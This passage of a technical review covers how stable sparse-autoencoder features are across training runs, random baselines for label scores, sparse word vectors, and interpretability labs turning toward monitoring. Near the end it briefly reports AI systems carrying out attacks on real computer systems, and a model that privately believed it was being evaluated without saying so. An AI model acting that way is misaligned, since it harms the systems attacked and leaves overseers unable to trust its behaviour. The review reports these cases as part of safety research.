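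Dimensions that appeared in more runs had better automatic label scores on average, but some of the unshared ones were also easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The dimension matched to it in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine between the two was 0.10. A clear theme is therefore poor evidence that a dimension will appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's states, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

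*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) similarly finds that the features change with dictionary size, whereas canonical units would be the same at any size. A second autoencoder trained on the first one's dictionary can also break its directions into more specific ones. The designer's choice of dictionary size is therefore a source of arbitrariness in addition to the random seed.

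The most detailed study of seeds is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 dimensions on GPT-2. For each dimension in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a dictionary direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average dimension reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Most either came back almost every time or almost never, with few in between. They called a dimension stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

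| | Stable dimensions | Unstable dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens for which a dimension is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Directions they effectively span, as a share of the state's length | 80–81% | 59–65% |

The unstable dimensions mostly track spelling, punctuation and fragments of words, and they have less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable dimensions as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones' lower activity, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than switching off the stable ones did.

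The last row of the table suggests why these dimensions don't reappear across runs. They are concentrated in a smaller region of the space, and nearly the same region appears in every run, but each run divides it along different directions. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule. The same freedom of rotation made SVD's axes arbitrary, but here it affects only part of the dictionary.

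The 75% and the 42% aren't directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose used a different model and twice as many dimensions, and required the encoders to match as well as the decoders. The matching algorithm explains little of the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly identical results when they also paired dimensions one to one.

The amount of training data affects stability too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With one autoencoder design for Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the dimensions closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, and automatic label scores were sometimes better with less data. Choosing training states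 that were as different from one another as possible gave better label scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, although random sampling preserved reconstruction better. A high label score can therefore reflect how researchers sampled the data, and neither a high score nor good reconstruction shows that another run would find the same dimensions.

### When two runs must agree

Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on different amounts of data will converge on the same dictionary if several conditions hold. The hardest condition is that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its dimensions. Nelson and colleagues study when this is so. They call an autoencoder identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, ignoring the order and sign of the dimensions. This is a modest requirement. Two runs must agree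 if both are to be right about the concepts that the model uses, but they could also agree and both miss those concepts.

The same vector can have different codes even when the dictionary is fixed. With the three directions for fruit, trees and fruit trees, the vector for "orchard" had infinitely many exact codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the inputs just as accurately but activates different dimensions.

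The standard way to exclude such rivals is the restricted isometry property, which requires that for every sufficiently sparse code *z*,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where δ is a number below 1. In words, a vector rebuilt from a few directions must be about as long as its code. If two different sparse codes gave the same vector, their difference would be a code that rebuilds zero, and zero is too short. The dictionary for "orchard" fails in this way. The weights (−0.71, −0.71, 1) have a squared length of 2, but the vector they rebuild has length 0.

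Testing every combination of 40 dimensions out of 4,096 is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations that occur in the data, taking two inputs at a time. They prove that two autoencoders nearly agree if both meet this requirement, rebuild their inputs accurately, and have dimensions that occur in sufficiently varied combinations. For each dimension, some pairs of inputs must share that dimension and no other. A code that activates "starts with S" every time it activates "short" breaks this rule, because any two inputs that share "short" also share "starts with S". Themes that imply one another are common in language, so the condition is hard to meet.

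They then measured the agreement between runs for four designs, each with 40 active dimensions. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched directions, ignoring sign. Code overlap is the number of dimensions active in both runs' codes for an input, divided by the number active in either:

| Design | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, DINOv2 | Code overlap, DINOv2 |
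|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK (signed) | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty for breaking the isometry condition | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of the 40 active dimensions for a typical token. For the signed design on Pythia, the figure is about 31. Between about a quarter and nearly half of the themes in a typical token's code would therefore be different in the next run.

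The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but the least agreement between runs, so choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction error would select the least repeatable one. On the simpler of two sets of artificial data, its runs agreed almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real states gets stuck in different places in different runs.

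### Readable dimensions in an untrained network

Even a dimension that appears in every run may reflect the text fed to a model rather than anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model label and score 100 dimensions from each autoencoder.

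The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that "pear" never had the same input twice, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control, a network with random weights, still receives the same vector each time "pear" occurs, and its layers scramble that vector without destroying the pattern. An autoencoder can therefore recover a dimension that is active for "pear". The label "the word *pear*" will be correct because it describes the text, whether or not the network has learned anything.

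Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each dimension, and here the trained and random models differed. In the trained models, dimensions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented abstract themes. In the random models, dimensions responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The experiment therefore shows that a good label score can't be used to distinguish a learned concept from a recurring word, but it doesn't show that the dimensions of trained models are artefacts.

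The objection is weaker against NNSE and SINr, which are meant to describe how words occur in text, so their dimensions should reflect the text. The objection matters for sparse autoencoders because researchers use them to learn about the model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline the dictionary directions were random and fixed. In another the encoder's directions were. A third let the dictionary directions move during training, but only as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the comparison came out as follows:

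| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the input accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising known concepts from a few dimensions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute of the model's output without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They are right, but the baselines learn more than the word "random" suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with some other, meaningful direction. The encoder in this baseline can also learn when each dimension should be active, and a labeller reads those activations. High label scores for random directions also fit the finding that people saw patterns in the sentences that scored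 highest on random directions in BERT.

Their test with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the correct features were known. They generated 100-dimension vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct code length and number of active dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered almost no features, and one of them found only three. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The missed features were mostly rare themes, which are a main reason for using a long code.

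### What sparse word vectors are good for

A person might accept some instability in return for vectors that do a job well. For word embeddings, the price of readability in ordinary tasks is small. The binary SPOWV codes even did slightly better than the GloVe vectors they came from, on tasks that were mostly classification. Prouteau and colleagues compared SPINE and SINr with Word2vec on three tests of word similarity. The scores are correlations with human ratings, averaged over ten runs:

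| Collection and test | Word2vec | SPINE | SINr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MEN | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Smaller, WS353 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Smaller, SCWS | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Larger, MEN | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Larger, WS353 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Larger, SCWS | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Word2vec scores highest in every row. Prouteau and colleagues put the largest gap at 7 points, but in their figures SPINE trails by 10 and 12 points on two tests with the smaller collection. With more text, the gaps shrink to between 3 and 8 points.

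The same vectors did better at sorting words into categories. Across five sets of words and both collections, Word2vec scored highest of the three in eight of ten comparisons. SINr scored highest in the other two, once for verbs and once for grouping nouns by concreteness. On the larger collection, SINr scored 0.786 on one set of nouns, against 0.798 for Word2vec. Users who want to inspect the dimensions lose little accuracy on this task by choosing SINr, though those who only need similarities have no reason to switch from Word2vec.

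### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers expected more from sparse autoencoders than from readable word vectors. They hoped to detect a concept inside a model and change the model's behaviour by changing that concept. Several results in 2025 were discouraging. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies in which autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks, including Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), and studies in which autoencoders did worse than expected in applications, including one from 2025 by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

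When the concept is known in advance, a classifier trained on the model's states starts with an advantage over one trained on an autoencoder's code. Suppose a researcher has a thousand texts labelled as harmful or harmless. A classifier can search the model's states directly for the direction that best separates the two groups. The autoencoder computes its code from those same states, so the code can't contain any information that they lack, and it usually loses some. Recoding can still help if it puts the concept in a convenient form, for example when labelled examples are scarce.

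Peng and colleagues (2025) reply with the distinction in their paper's title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. People can't train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of, but an autoencoder needs no labels and produces a list of candidate themes for them to read.

This reply also means that instability matters less. A researcher who finds an unexpected theme can test it separately, for instance by collecting new texts and checking whether the theme predicts anything. If the theme is predictive, it doesn't matter that another seed would have missed it. Training several autoencoders and pooling their dimensions would make the list more complete. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the most stable dimensions in such a pool. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the model's states almost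 as well as ordinary autoencoders did.

Because the dimensions vary between runs, failing to find one for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks that concept. About a third of the dimensions in one of Paulo and Belrose's runs appeared in none of the other eight, so a model may represent deception even if a safety team finds no dimension for it. The hope of proving that a model will never lie by listing all its features depended on being able to rule out concepts in this way.

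### The laboratories change course

The large laboratories have since moved away from complete lists. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and that it would measure progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using as his first example Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. The company continued its work on sparse autoencoders, announcing Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after the team's post.

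A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team has also invested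 significantly in investigating the causes.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for inspecting a model's internal activity. It is an autoencoder that uses a written description in place of the sparse code. One language model turns an internal state into a description, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

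Unlike a list of themes, a description doesn't require anyone to guess each theme's label from its top passages. It can also show which themes belong together, for example that "pink" applies to the elephant and not to the ball beside it. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, as users of sparse autoencoders also have to do.

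A more radical proposal is to read the neurons directly, without recoding them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in single neurons. He counts the positive and negative ends of a neuron separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these ends have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Because neurons are part of the model itself, reading them would also avoid the dependence on random seeds that comes with training a second network.

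Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how far into a neuron's weaker activations the reader looks and on what counts as one job. They are also far higher than the figure from a 2023 project he worked on, which found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. If other researchers confirm the higher figure with human judges, much of the case for recoding a model's states into a longer code would no longer hold. The case for recoding word vectors would remain, because people demonstrably can't read their dimensions.
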